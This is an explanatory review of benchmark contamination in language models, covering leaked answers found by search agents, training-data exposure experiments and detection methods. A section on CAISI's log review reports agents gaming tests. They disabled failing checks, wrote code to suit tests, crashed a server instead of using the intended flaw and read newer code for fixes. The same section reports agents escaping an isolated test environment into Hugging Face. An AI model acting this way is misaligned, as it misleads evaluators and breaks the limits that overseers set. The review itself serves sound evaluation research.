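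Han and colleagues' method could only find copies on Hugging Face, and the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never opened that site. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA also fell when they limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release. This suggests that later pages had helped, although some may have contained legitimate information rather than test answers.

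In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used six medical benchmarks to study contamination from sites beyond Hugging Face. They separated three kinds of exposure: search results that point to a benchmark or exam site, pages that contain the question, and pages that contain both the question and its answer. The distinction matters because an agent can open a copy of a benchmark that doesn't include the answers.

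Their main agent, Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research, found pages with the answers to almost a quarter of the questions it attempted in MedMCQA, an older set based on medical exams. The rate was much lower on newer benchmarks (about 1% on MedXpertQA, for example). Exam preparation sites, question banks and forums had copied the older questions many times. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from MedQA, another older set. Agents may therefore find leaked answers far more often than the 3% in the earlier study, at least on old and popular tests.

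### Finding an answer and exploiting the grader

Agents that can run code have more ways to find test answers, and can also get credit without them. Hamin and Edelman reported in November 2025 that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had searched the logs of its past tests for both kinds of shortcut. CAISI gave a language model each log, a list of known tricks and information about the intended solution. People then checked the successful shortcuts that the model flagged.

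| Benchmark | What the model did | Kind of shortcut | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the web for solutions | Found the answer | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a newer version of the code | Found the answer | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | Exploited the grader | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Crashed the server without using the intended security flaw | Exploited the grader | 4.8% |

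Each figure is a lower bound, because the review may have missed some cases. The figures also average over models that behaved very differently. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found only one model, OpenAI's o3, that succeeded by reading newer code, which it did on 2 of 498 tasks (0.4% of its runs). On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges from past competitions, GPT-5 succeeded three times by finding solutions online and o3 once, while none of the older or weaker models did. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to what current agents do.

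An agent can sometimes find test answers without using the internet. CAISI had accidentally left the solution to one Cybench challenge in a configuration file, and agents found it. Claude Opus 4 searched a project's history and saw later changes to the code, although CAISI found no case in which the model saw the fix for its task.

Angulo and colleagues call a shortcut contamination if the model learned something about the answer, and grader exploitation if the model changed how the grader treats its work. o3 downloaded a newer version of a library to see how somebody had fixed the bug, which is contamination because it learned the answer. OpenAI's o4-mini exploited the grader when it turned off a check that was failing because of a bug. The tests then passed, although the model hadn't found the correct fix or written one of its own.

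The high rate on CVE-Bench shows how much a weak grader can matter. The benchmark asks an agent to attack a server through a known security flaw, and in some tasks the grader only checks whether the server has stopped responding. GPT-4o passed one of these tasks by flooding the server with random data. CAISI's version had just 15 tasks, and several models exploited the same few loopholes, so the 4.8% rate reflects those tasks more than hacking tests in general.

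Both kinds of shortcut raise a score without the model using the ability being tested, but they need different remedies. Cutting off the internet wouldn't have stopped o4-mini from disabling the check, and o3 could still have read the fix even with a better grader. Neither remedy depends on whether the model meant to cheat. CAISI's *Background* defines cheating by what the evaluator intended, because a score obtained through a loophole is a poor measure of ability even if the model broke no explicit rule.

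Acquired contamination depends on what the model can reach in each run, so a benchmark's creators can't rule it out for later testers, who have to control it themselves. Epoch AI, for example, says on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it runs the benchmark without network access and deletes all project history after the date of the original issue. Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, and public accounts differ on whether they were looking for the answers.

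## How much does exposure to test material raise a score?

OpenAI's probe of SWE-bench Verified established that models had seen parts of the test, but not how many points this was worth. A model can meet an item in training and still answer it exactly as it would have anyway. Inflation therefore depends on the share of items the model has seen, f, and on its average gain from having seen them, d:

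**k = f × d**

If a model has seen 30% of a benchmark's items, and this raises its success rate on them by 20 points, its score rises by 6 points.

Exposure adds nothing on items the model would solve anyway. A strong model that would solve 90% of the exposed items unaided can therefore gain at most 10 points on them, or 3 points on the whole benchmark, while a weak model that would solve only 20% could gain up to 80 points on them, or 24 on the whole benchmark.

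To measure the gain from exposure (d) directly, researchers would need two versions of a model, one trained with the test items and one without. Training both is too expensive for a frontier model, so they use small models or brief extra training. For finished models, they estimate the gain by comparing results on items that were in the training data with results on items that weren't.

### Copies of a test in the training data

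In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small models from scratch, ranging from 34 million to 344 million parameters. The training text included as many as 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions.

Ten or fewer copies of the test material hardly changed the share of problems the models solved. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. Larger models benefited more than smaller ones from the same number of copies.

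These gains came from memorisation. When the team reworded the problems or changed their numbers, the models solved almost none, just like models that had never seen the test. Models this small can't do competition mathematics, so they couldn't work out the altered problems.

The number of copies can mislead unless the amount of other training text is also given. The MATH test is about 1.4 million tokens long, so 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training text and a fifth of the smallest model's. Meta's Llama 3 70B was reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens, and 100 copies would make up about 0.001% of that.

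The team also measured each model's loss on the reference solutions, which is lower the better the model predicts their text. For each number of copies, they fitted a scaling law, a curve that relates loss L to training compute C:

**L = E + A × C^(−α)**

The second term shrinks as compute grows, so E is the loss that models would approach with unlimited compute. With no copies, the estimate of E was 3.59, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 3% for each correct token. With 316 copies, the estimate was 0.035, which corresponds to a probability of about 97%.

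With even one copy of the test in the training text, almost all the models reached a loss below 3.59, the estimated limit for unlimited compute spent on clean text. That estimate extrapolates a curve from five small model sizes. One copy made almost no difference to the number of problems the models solved.

Sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, had a large effect on memorised answers. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token. Scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56, but raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for models with little contamination.

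Random sampling lowers accuracy more on long solutions, because one wrong token can lead the model away from the memorised text. If each token had a 99% chance of being right, the model would reproduce a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time. For the largest model trained with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

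A model reproducing a memorised solution gives later tokens a higher probability than earlier ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss on the t-th token was roughly c + a × t^(−b). If c is well above zero, the chance of completing a solution shrinks exponentially with its length. If c is close to zero and b is greater than 1, the chance levels off above zero, so a model trained on enough copies can recall even very long solutions.

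### How much later training erases

A model usually trains on a great deal of other text after it trains on a test item, and may forget the item. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) studied this in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, using seven multiple-choice benchmarks. They kept 10,000 questions out of the training text and inserted others between 4 and 144 times. Each group of questions had the same mix of benchmarks, so any difference in accuracy between groups was due to exposure.

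The table shows accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as the Chinchilla rule.

| Parameters | Not exposed | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies added between 6 and 16 points here, while ten copies of MATH added almost nothing. Test format probably explains much of the difference. On a multiple-choice question, the right option only has to become slightly more likely than the others, but on MATH the model has to reproduce a whole solution.

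Longer training on fresh text shrank these gains. For the smallest model, 12 copies raised the score by 18 points when training used twice the Chinchilla amount of text, but had no detectable effect at 15 times the Chinchilla amount. In another run, the team inserted all the copies early, and further training on fresh text equal to five times the Chinchilla amount erased the effect of even 144 copies.

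The team also tested OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. They exposed a partly trained version to four benchmarks, four times each, which raised its accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared.

Schaeffer and colleagues found the same tendency on MATH. Extra training on fresh text lowered the test loss of clean models but raised that of contaminated ones. Fine-tuning on MATH's training problems lowered the loss for models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test and raised it for those that had seen more. The heavily contaminated models apparently forgot memorised solutions faster than they learned to solve problems. A result that gets worse after relevant training can therefore be a sign of contamination.

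Models forget less when the copies are spread through the training text. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, seven times the Chinchilla amount. Four copies left a gain of about one point, while 144 copies left a gain of 19 points. A popular benchmark is likely to be closer to the 144-copy case, because websites keep repeating its questions.

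Larger models gain more from exposure to test material and take longer to forget it. In the OLMo experiments, the 7-billion-parameter model needed about 5.9 times as much text as the 1-billion-parameter model to forget to the same degree, which matched the ratio of their sizes. How much of the gain a large model keeps therefore depends on whether the amount of training text increased along with model size.

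Bordt and colleagues also used weight decay, a training setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every step, to estimate forgetting in much larger runs. An early update keeps only a fraction of its size, equal to the product of (1 − learning rate × weight decay) over all later steps. By this estimate, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end, but Llama 3 405B only the first 10%. In the team's small experiments, models forgot faster than estimated, so both figures may be too low. Still, they give little reason to assume that a very large model forgets most of its training data.

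Exposure to test material near the end of training leaves a model little time to forget it. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle test, in the data for Olmo 3 Instruct's reinforcement learning, which comes late in training. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

If a few copies of a test appear early in a long training run, forgetting probably removes most of their effect on the score. It removes much less when the test appears throughout the training text or in the final stages of training.

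### Paired models trained on opposite halves of a test

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the gain from exposure while holding item difficulty fixed. In each task, the model completes a database query or a short Python function by choosing one of four values. An invented private register determines the correct value, which can't be inferred from the task. A model that hasn't seen the register can only guess, so it should be right 25% of the time.

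For each model and type of task, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how the model behaves. Adapter A learned the register's answers for half the tasks, and adapter B learned those for the other half. Both adapters then attempted every task 16 times. The estimand, the quantity the experiment is designed to estimate, is the average difference between the two:

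**d = average over all tasks of (success rate of the adapter that saw the answer − success rate of the adapter that didn't)**

Each task is compared with itself, so differences in difficulty between tasks don't affect the result. The experiment covered 1,024 tasks of each type and two models, Mistral 7B and Google's Gemma 4 31B. Singh also tested reworded tasks and tasks with renamed data fields, without training the models further.

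| Model and task type | Not exposed | Exposed | Gain (points) | Gain after rewording | Gain after renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, database | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma, database | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

All twelve gains are clearly above zero. They apply to exposed items, so a model that had seen 30% of a benchmark in this way would score about 1 to 3 points higher.

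In *LeakScale*, the gains remained after rewording, but on MATH they disappeared, probably because the models had memorised different things. On MATH, a model had to recall a long solution that it associated with a particular wording. In *LeakScale*, it had to recall one fact attached to a code, and the code stayed the same when the rest of the task changed.

These gains are a poor guide to how much exposure would raise scores on ordinary benchmarks. The facts were artificial, and each appeared 32 times in each of two formats. Scores also had 75 points of room to improve, more than on a real test, where a model can often work out an answer it hasn't memorised. Even so, exposure turned only about 4% to 14% of failures into successes.

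Singh trained only one adapter for each half of each combination, so the results don't show how much the gains would vary if the training were repeated. Settings such as temperature also differed between combinations, so it isn't safe to conclude that one model gains more from exposure than the other.

### Comparing clean and dirty items

Developers have the training data for their own models, so they can use an easier method, which OpenAI applied to GPT-3 in 2020. They search the data for text that overlaps with the test items, label the items with overlap "dirty" and the rest "clean", and compare the model's scores on the two groups.

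Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, a different team from the one behind LeakScale, used a version of this comparison. They subtracted the score on clean items from the score on the whole benchmark. If a share f of the items is dirty, the result is:

**S(all) − S(clean) = f × (S(dirty) − S(clean))**

This is the inflation formula with the gap between dirty and clean items in place of d. It gives the right answer only if the model would have scored equally well on both groups without exposure.

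Suppose 30% of the items are dirty, and a model scores 80% on them and 60% on the rest. The method estimates inflation of 6 points. If the dirty items are easier, and the model would have scored 75% on them without having seen them, the true inflation is 1.5 points. If they are harder, and it would have scored 50%, the true inflation is 9 points.

Difficulty and overlap are probably related. For instance, famous facts appear on many web pages, and models tend to know them whether or not they have seen the test question. The comparison can't separate this kind of knowledge from memory of the test.

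Singh and colleagues addressed a different weakness, the difficulty of deciding where to draw the line between clean and dirty items. A strict definition of "dirty" leaves some exposed items in the clean group, which raises that group's score and hides the inflation. A loose definition labels items dirty because of harmless overlaps, such as a common phrase in a mathematics problem. The team gave every item an overlap score between 0 and 1, then chose the threshold for each model and benchmark that made the estimated gain largest relative to its standard error.

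They applied this to seven models and 13 benchmarks and found much larger effects than developers had usually reported. For Llama 1 65B, the estimated effect was 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and 18 points on HumanEval, a programming test. It was at least 10 points on three other benchmarks.

These estimates may be too high. Choosing the threshold with the strongest result, like reporting the best of 20 prompts, means that some of the apparent gain will be luck. The method also assumes that a bigger gap indicates a better threshold, but the threshold may only be separating easy items from hard ones. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this risk and describe their results as correlational.

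Larger Llama models seemed to gain more from exposure than smaller ones on GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and MMLU. But smaller models gained more on TriviaQA, HellaSwag and two other tests, probably because the larger ones already answered most of the uncontaminated items correctly.

Developers still compare scores by how much test items overlap with the training data. *HRM-Text* (2026), a report on two small language models, labelled items clean if less than 20% of their text overlapped and dirty if at least 80% did. On the reading test DROP, overlap had a statistically significant effect on the larger model's score when a match had to be at least 13 tokens long, but not when it had to be at least 20. The model still scored 81.1 on 5,904 items without any overlap, so copied questions can't explain most of its performance.

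### A new version of a school arithmetic test

Researchers without access to the training data can write a new test that closely matches the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems written by people without help from language models. If the two tests are equally hard, a lower score on the new one suggests that the old score is inflated.

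The team matched the tests on the estimated number of steps per problem and the size of the answers, then checked the match in several ways. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Other volunteers solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes. Two models whose training data predated GSM8K did about equally well on both tests.

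Some models did up to 8% worse on the new test. Scores fell for almost every model in Microsoft's Phi family and Mistral's family, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Even the models whose scores fell had real ability. Phi-2 scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of the new problems.

The leading models may have had cleaner training data, but Zhang and colleagues thought it more likely that these models could solve the problems even without having seen them. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. A small gap on an easy test is therefore weak evidence that a model has never seen the test. The same exposure to a harder test could still inflate the model's score.

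Leaked questions probably weren't the only reason for the drops. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K, a possible sign that it was in their training data, tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model with extra mathematical training, had one of the largest drops although it didn't assign the text especially high probability. The Llemma models assigned it very high probability, yet their scores barely dropped. Developers may also have trained on similar problems, or chosen which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score.

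### Gains from similar items

A model can also benefit from training on problems that are equivalent to test items but worded differently. Spiesberger and colleagues call this soft contamination. They count a training example as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. In Olmo 3's training data, they found at least one semantic duplicate for every item in MBPP (short Python exercises) and for 76% of the items in CodeForces (competitive programming problems).

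Researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or semantic duplicates of half of a benchmark's items, then tested it on both halves. MuSR tests reasoning about long stories.

| Benchmark | Type of duplicate | Gain on the seen half (points) | Gain on the unseen half (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact | 21.9 | 21.3 |
| MuSR | Semantic | 19.7 to 21.5 | 20.0 to 21.9 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact | 11.5 | 6.5 |
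| ZebraLogic | Semantic | −8.9 to 2.3 | −8.5 to −0.1 |
| MBPP | Exact | 16.6 | 2.4 |
| MBPP | Semantic | 8.7 | 7.2 |

On MuSR, the model improved as much on items it hasn't seen as on items it has. The simple formula would give inflation of about 10 points, because half the items were exposed and the gain on them was about 20. The whole score actually rose by about 20. A more complete formula adds the average gain on unexposed items, h:

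**k = f × d + (1 − f) × h**

A comparison of clean and dirty items would show no inflation in this case, because both halves improved equally. A newly written test of the same kind could also fail to show it.

Whether these gains count as inflation depends on how broad an ability the score is meant to measure, so the team checked whether the models also improved on related tests. After training on MuSR duplicates, Olmo 3 did no better on True Detective, a set of mystery puzzles, but its score there was already close to chance before the training. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised its HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, so it seems to have learned something about programming that helps beyond one benchmark.

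Spiesberger and colleagues then tested a more realistic level of contamination. They estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples were semantic duplicates of any given MBPP item, so they fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples each, including four duplicates of every item in half of MuSR. After ten passes through the data, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than versions trained on clean data.

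That figure probably overstates the effect on a typical benchmark. The team based the amount of exposure on MBPP, whose simple exercises appear widely, but applied it to MuSR, for which they had found no natural duplicates. MuSR-style problems also made up 5% of the fine-tuning data. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean version's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes. The contaminated version scored only about 5 points above 57.4%.

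Forgetting may reduce the effect of soft contamination less than it reduces the effect of exact copies. The duplicates of MBPP items appeared in every stage of Olmo 3's training that the team searched, including the late ones, and models best retain material that recurs throughout training. The experiments can't confirm this, because the models were trained on the duplicates in the last stage and had no chance to forget them.

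## Can exposure to test material be detected?

The researchers in the last section knew what their models had been trained on because they chose the data. Anyone checking a finished model has to work this out, and the methods available depend on what they can access. A developer can search the training data. Someone who can read the probability a model gives to each token can check whether those probabilities suggest the model was trained on a particular text. Users of most commercial models can see only the answers.

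### Searching the training data

In 2020, OpenAI sorted GPT-3's test items into clean and dirty by matching n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. In this kind of check, the developer splits each test item into overlapping runs, searches the training data for each one, and calculates how much of the item lies inside a match. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) describes a later version, for Llama 2, that allows some mismatched words within a match.

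Outsiders can run similar searches on public data. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* searches for 24 benchmarks in two public training sets, the Pile and DCLM, and in six crawls from 2025 in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The table shows the share of dirty items for some of these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Pile | DCLM | Lowest of six crawls | Highest of six crawls |
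|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2% | 28.4% | 9.0% | 13.5% |
| GSM8K | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 74.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 40.0% |
| SQuAD | 2.8% | 40.1% | 1.5% | 33.0% |
| MBPP | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

GSM8K's lowest and highest figures come from consecutive crawls in the list, probably because the later crawl included a copy of most of the test. A model's exposure can therefore depend on which crawls its developer used and how thoroughly the developer filtered them.

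A match can be a false alarm even when it is found in a model's actual training data. Under the tool's guidelines, users search for the question in question-answering tests, so a match doesn't show that the answer was there too. For reading tests, they search for the passage, and many of SQuAD's matches may just be copies of the Wikipedia articles its passages come from.

Detection methods can miss test items that have been reworded or translated. Cheng and colleagues cite evidence that training on translated test items can raise scores on the English originals while evading existing detectors. The MBPP row suggests that exact matching can overlook many items. It finds at most 1.8% of them in any of these collections, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data by meaning and found an equivalent of every item. Short items are also hard to detect, because an item with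 fewer than n words contains no run of n words, and a smaller n produces more accidental matches.

### Testing whether a single text is familiar

Training raises the probability that a model gives to the text it trains on. Membership inference uses this to guess whether a particular text was in the training data. The simplest version averages the log probabilities of all the tokens. Min-K%, which Weijia Shi and colleagues proposed in 2023, averages only the least probable ones:

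**Min-K%(x) = (1/|E|) × the sum of log p(token) over the tokens in E**

E is the set of the k% of tokens in text x with the lowest probabilities, given the text before them. An unfamiliar text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns a low probability, and a memorised one contains fewer. Suppose a text has ten tokens and k is 20, so E contains two tokens. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.02, the score, which is the mean of their natural logarithms, is −4.3. If they are 0.1 and 0.2, the score is −2.0, which makes earlier exposure more likely. The tester sets a threshold and treats texts that score above it as seen.

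Predictable text, such as a standard legal notice, can score highly even if it was not in the training data. A text that the model saw only once, or in different words, can score too low to be detected. In a short item, the result may depend on one or two tokens.

Researchers usually measure these methods by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 50%. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that most methods barely beat guessing on models of up to 12 billion parameters. They attributed this partly to training, because the models had seen a huge amount of text only a few times. Seen and unseen texts also overlapped, which made them harder to tell apart.

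Some earlier successes came from badly matched test sets. One popular set, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia articles written before 2017 as seen texts and articles written since the start of 2023 as unseen ones. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple classifier that looked only at the words, without using the model, identified 94.7% of the seen articles with a 5% false-alarm rate, which was better than the best published method on that set.

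*CheckMIABench* avoids this problem by using models saved partway through training. The developers had shuffled the training data, so texts the model had already processed should be just like those it had not yet reached. Six methods, including Min-K%, had AUCs of 49–51% on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and none was significantly better than chance. However, the models had seen most of these texts only once, and a benchmark question that appears on hundreds of web pages may be easier to detect.

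The 2026 Poisoned Chalice competition gave entrants full access to the models and asked them to identify code files from the training data. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan et al., 2026) describes two entries and three standard methods. The winner, SERSEM, gave more weight to comments and long names than to routine syntax, and used the model's internal activations. Its AUC was 77% on StarCoder2-3B and 75% on Mellum, which entrants couldn't use during development. The other four methods scored between 56% and 61%.

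The winning score may be somewhat too high. To remove obvious differences in vocabulary between seen and unseen files, the organisers trained a classifier on the words in the files and kept only the files it got wrong. The remaining seen files therefore had vocabulary typical of unseen files, and vice versa. A method that learned from the labelled examples could have exploited this reversed pattern.

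*Excess Separability* (2026) reports that using internal activations to detect contamination gave unreliable results, and it did not confirm contamination in any of the models it audited.

### The order of the items

A whole benchmark provides more evidence of exposure than a single item. Many benchmarks are files that list their items in an arbitrary order. If a model was not trained on the file, the published order should be no more probable under the model than any other. Training on the file teaches the model to predict each item from the ones before it, which makes the published order more probable.

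Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. The tester joins the items in their published order and records the log probability that the model gives to the whole text. The tester then does the same for m random shuffles and calculates:

**p = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (m + 1)**

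Suppose the model assigns the published order a higher probability than any of 999 shuffles. Then p is (0 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1/1000. If the model never saw the file, all 1,000 orders are equally likely to rank first, so the published order would do so by chance once in 1,000 tests on average. If 49 shuffles had been more probable, p would be 50/1000, or 5%. A small p is strong evidence of exposure, but it isn't the probability that the model never saw the file.

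With 999 shuffles, p can't fall below 1/1000, however clear the evidence is. A second version of the test divides the file into, say, 50 blocks and compares the probability of each block's published order with the average for its shuffles. A t-test then checks whether the published orders are more probable overall. For one benchmark, this gave a p of about 2 in 100 billion. The first version would need roughly 100 billion shuffles to match that.

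Oren and colleagues tried the test on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, after adding between 1 and 100 copies of each of ten benchmarks to its training data. Most of the benchmarks had about 1,000 items. The test detected every benchmark with at least ten copies and sometimes detected one with only two. On four public models, it found little evidence of widespread contamination.

False alarms occur mainly when a benchmark's examples are not in an arbitrary order. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to several models with about 7 billion parameters and reported contamination in all but one, at a threshold of p < 0.001. One of the flagged benchmarks was XQuAD, which has several questions about each passage. If its file keeps those questions together, a model could assign the published order a higher probability than other orders without ever having seen it.

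The test misses exposure if the developer shuffled the items before training, or if the training data included them separately, from different websites. It can also miss a reworded copy, depending on how much of the original text and order remains.

### Adding another item as context

CoDeC also tests a whole benchmark, but doesn't depend on the order of its items. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, describe four steps:

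1. Record the average log probability of an item's tokens.
2. Put another item from the same benchmark in front of it and record the average again.
3. Subtract the first figure from the second to get Δ.
4. Repeat for every item and calculate the score:

**CoDeC score = number of items with Δ below 0 / total number of items**

If a benchmark is new to a model, putting an extra item from it in the prompt shows the model the benchmark's style and format, which usually makes the next item easier to predict. A model that has trained on the benchmark gains little from the extra item, which may disrupt its recall. The score is the percentage of items that become less probable when the extra item is added, so 85 items out of 100 gives a score of 85%. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning of contamination. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, though some reach 60%.

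CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K%. The task may have been fairly easy, because the unseen datasets dated from after each model's training cutoff and could differ from the seen ones in date and subject.

Rewording is less of a problem for CoDeC than for an exact search. Fine-tuning a model on altered MMLU questions still produced high CoDeC scores on the originals. But fine-tuning on some MMLU questions also raised the score on unseen ones, so legitimate practice material can cause a false alarm. Zawalski and colleagues accept that a high score doesn't prove the benchmark was in the training data. Highly varied benchmarks can also score fairly high, because a random item gives little information about the next one. And since CoDeC ignores the first ten tokens of each item, it has little to measure in very short items.

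### Working from answers alone

If a service doesn't reveal token probabilities, a tester can give the model the benchmark's name and the first part of an item, ask for the rest, and compare the result with the original. For a multiple-choice question, the tester can hide one of the options. Hiding a wrong option is the better test, because subject knowledge may be enough to produce the right answer but is rarely enough to produce the exact wording of a wrong one. OpenAI used an elaborate version of this method in its probe of SWE-bench Verified.

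A model is unlikely to complete a long, unusual passage accurately unless it has seen the passage before. Formulaic text, or a short item missing only a few guessable words, can cause a false alarm. Zawalski and colleagues point out that missed exposure is more common. A model may have learned an answer without being able to recite the question, or may have seen the question only in translation. Its developer may also have trained it not to reproduce long passages.

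*ConStat* (2024) measures the effect of exposure on scores instead. The tester gives the suspect model and several reference models both the original benchmark and a second version. The reference models show what score on the original normally goes with a given score on the second version:

**estimated inflation = actual score on the original − score expected from the second version**

Suppose reference models that score 60% on the second version usually score 65% on the original. If the suspect model scores 60% on the second version and 75% on the original, its estimated inflation is 10 points. The comparison with reference models accounts for differences in difficulty, so the two versions don't have to be equally hard, whereas GSM8K and GSM1k did.

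Comparing a model's scores on two versions of a benchmark can detect different problems, depending on the second version. Rewording the items reveals whether the model has memorised their exact wording, but a model that has memorised the underlying answers may do well on both versions. New items can reveal that kind of memorisation. A different benchmark for the same skill can show whether the model has specialised in the original one.

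*ConStat* validated its method on 70 models trained with different kinds and amounts of contamination, excluding nine because their training had gone wrong. In this setting, the method was the only one that detected contamination reliably, though it missed one of 18 models fine-tuned on one benchmark. It can still raise a false alarm if the suspect model has a genuine strength that helps more on the original version of the benchmark. If the reference models are contaminated too, an inflated score may look normal.

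### Results on real benchmarks

*Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) reviewed 50 papers on detection and found that all the methods rely on assumptions that may not hold for every model and dataset. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three leading methods on 25 models. The methods were correct in 201 (60%) of the 335 tests where the right answer was known.

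One of the three was CoDeC. Another, LLM Dataset Inference, combines weak signals from many texts to test whether a suspect set is more familiar to the model than a comparable unseen set. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference works similarly but uses another model to write the comparison texts. Adding up the results by method gives:

| Method | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 of 144 | 73% |
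| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 of 47 | 53% |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 | 49% |

CoDeC's inconclusive results count as failures here. The task was also harder than the one its developers had set, because CoDeC had to distinguish a benchmark's training questions from its test questions. In the first group of tests, it flagged both halves of every dataset, although the models had trained on only one half.

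LLM Dataset Inference did well when the comparison set closely matched the suspect set. On three OLMo 2 models, it correctly flagged the GSM8K training questions, but it also flagged the MMLU and DROP training questions, which the models hadn't trained on. The training and test questions of those two benchmarks probably differ in style or difficulty. The method was right in 12 of the 18 OLMo 2 cases, while always answering "not seen" would have been right in 15.

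Post-Hoc Dataset Inference needs a lot of text to imitate. With only 2,000 examples, its artificial texts were easy to tell from real ones, and the method got 12 of 32 cases right. With almost all of each dataset, it got 23 right. Few benchmarks are large enough to provide that much text.

Developers often train openly on a benchmark's training questions. *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (2024) warns that a detector may then flag the test questions as well, simply because they resemble the training questions.

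### Reasoning models and imperfect filters

Contamination is harder to detect in models that reason at length before answering. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, deliberately contaminated models with questions from six benchmarks and tested ten detectors on them. When the contamination came early in reasoning training, the best detector had an average AUC of 89%. A further stage of training lowered its AUC to 80% and brought several other detectors close to chance, although much of the inflation in benchmark scores remained.

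Detection was weaker still when the team contaminated models that could already reason well. Most detectors performed close to chance, and the one that had done best before averaged about 59%. Testers have the questions and answers but not the reasoning the model trained on. The contaminated models also became more confident on similar questions they hadn't seen, which removed the difference in confidence that detectors rely on.

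*When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Yu and Sakuma, 2026) shows that removing suspect items leaves some inflation in the score whenever the detector misses any leaked items. Suppose a model was exposed to 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 items, and exposure raises its accuracy on them by 40 percentage points. Its overall score is then 12 points too high. If a detector flags 60% of the exposed items and no others, removing the flagged items leaves 120 exposed items among the remaining 820, and the score is still almost 6 points too high.

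*Controllable Contamination Detection for Reliable LLM Evaluation with Statistical Guarantees* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines several detectors to filter a benchmark so that the share of contaminated items in what remains is below a chosen limit. If the detectors are weak, the method can presumably meet a strict limit only by discarding most of the benchmark. Chai and colleagues keep all the items and make small changes to the model's internal representation of each question to interfere with recall. This requires the model's weights and a less contaminated version for comparison, which outsiders don't have for a closed model.

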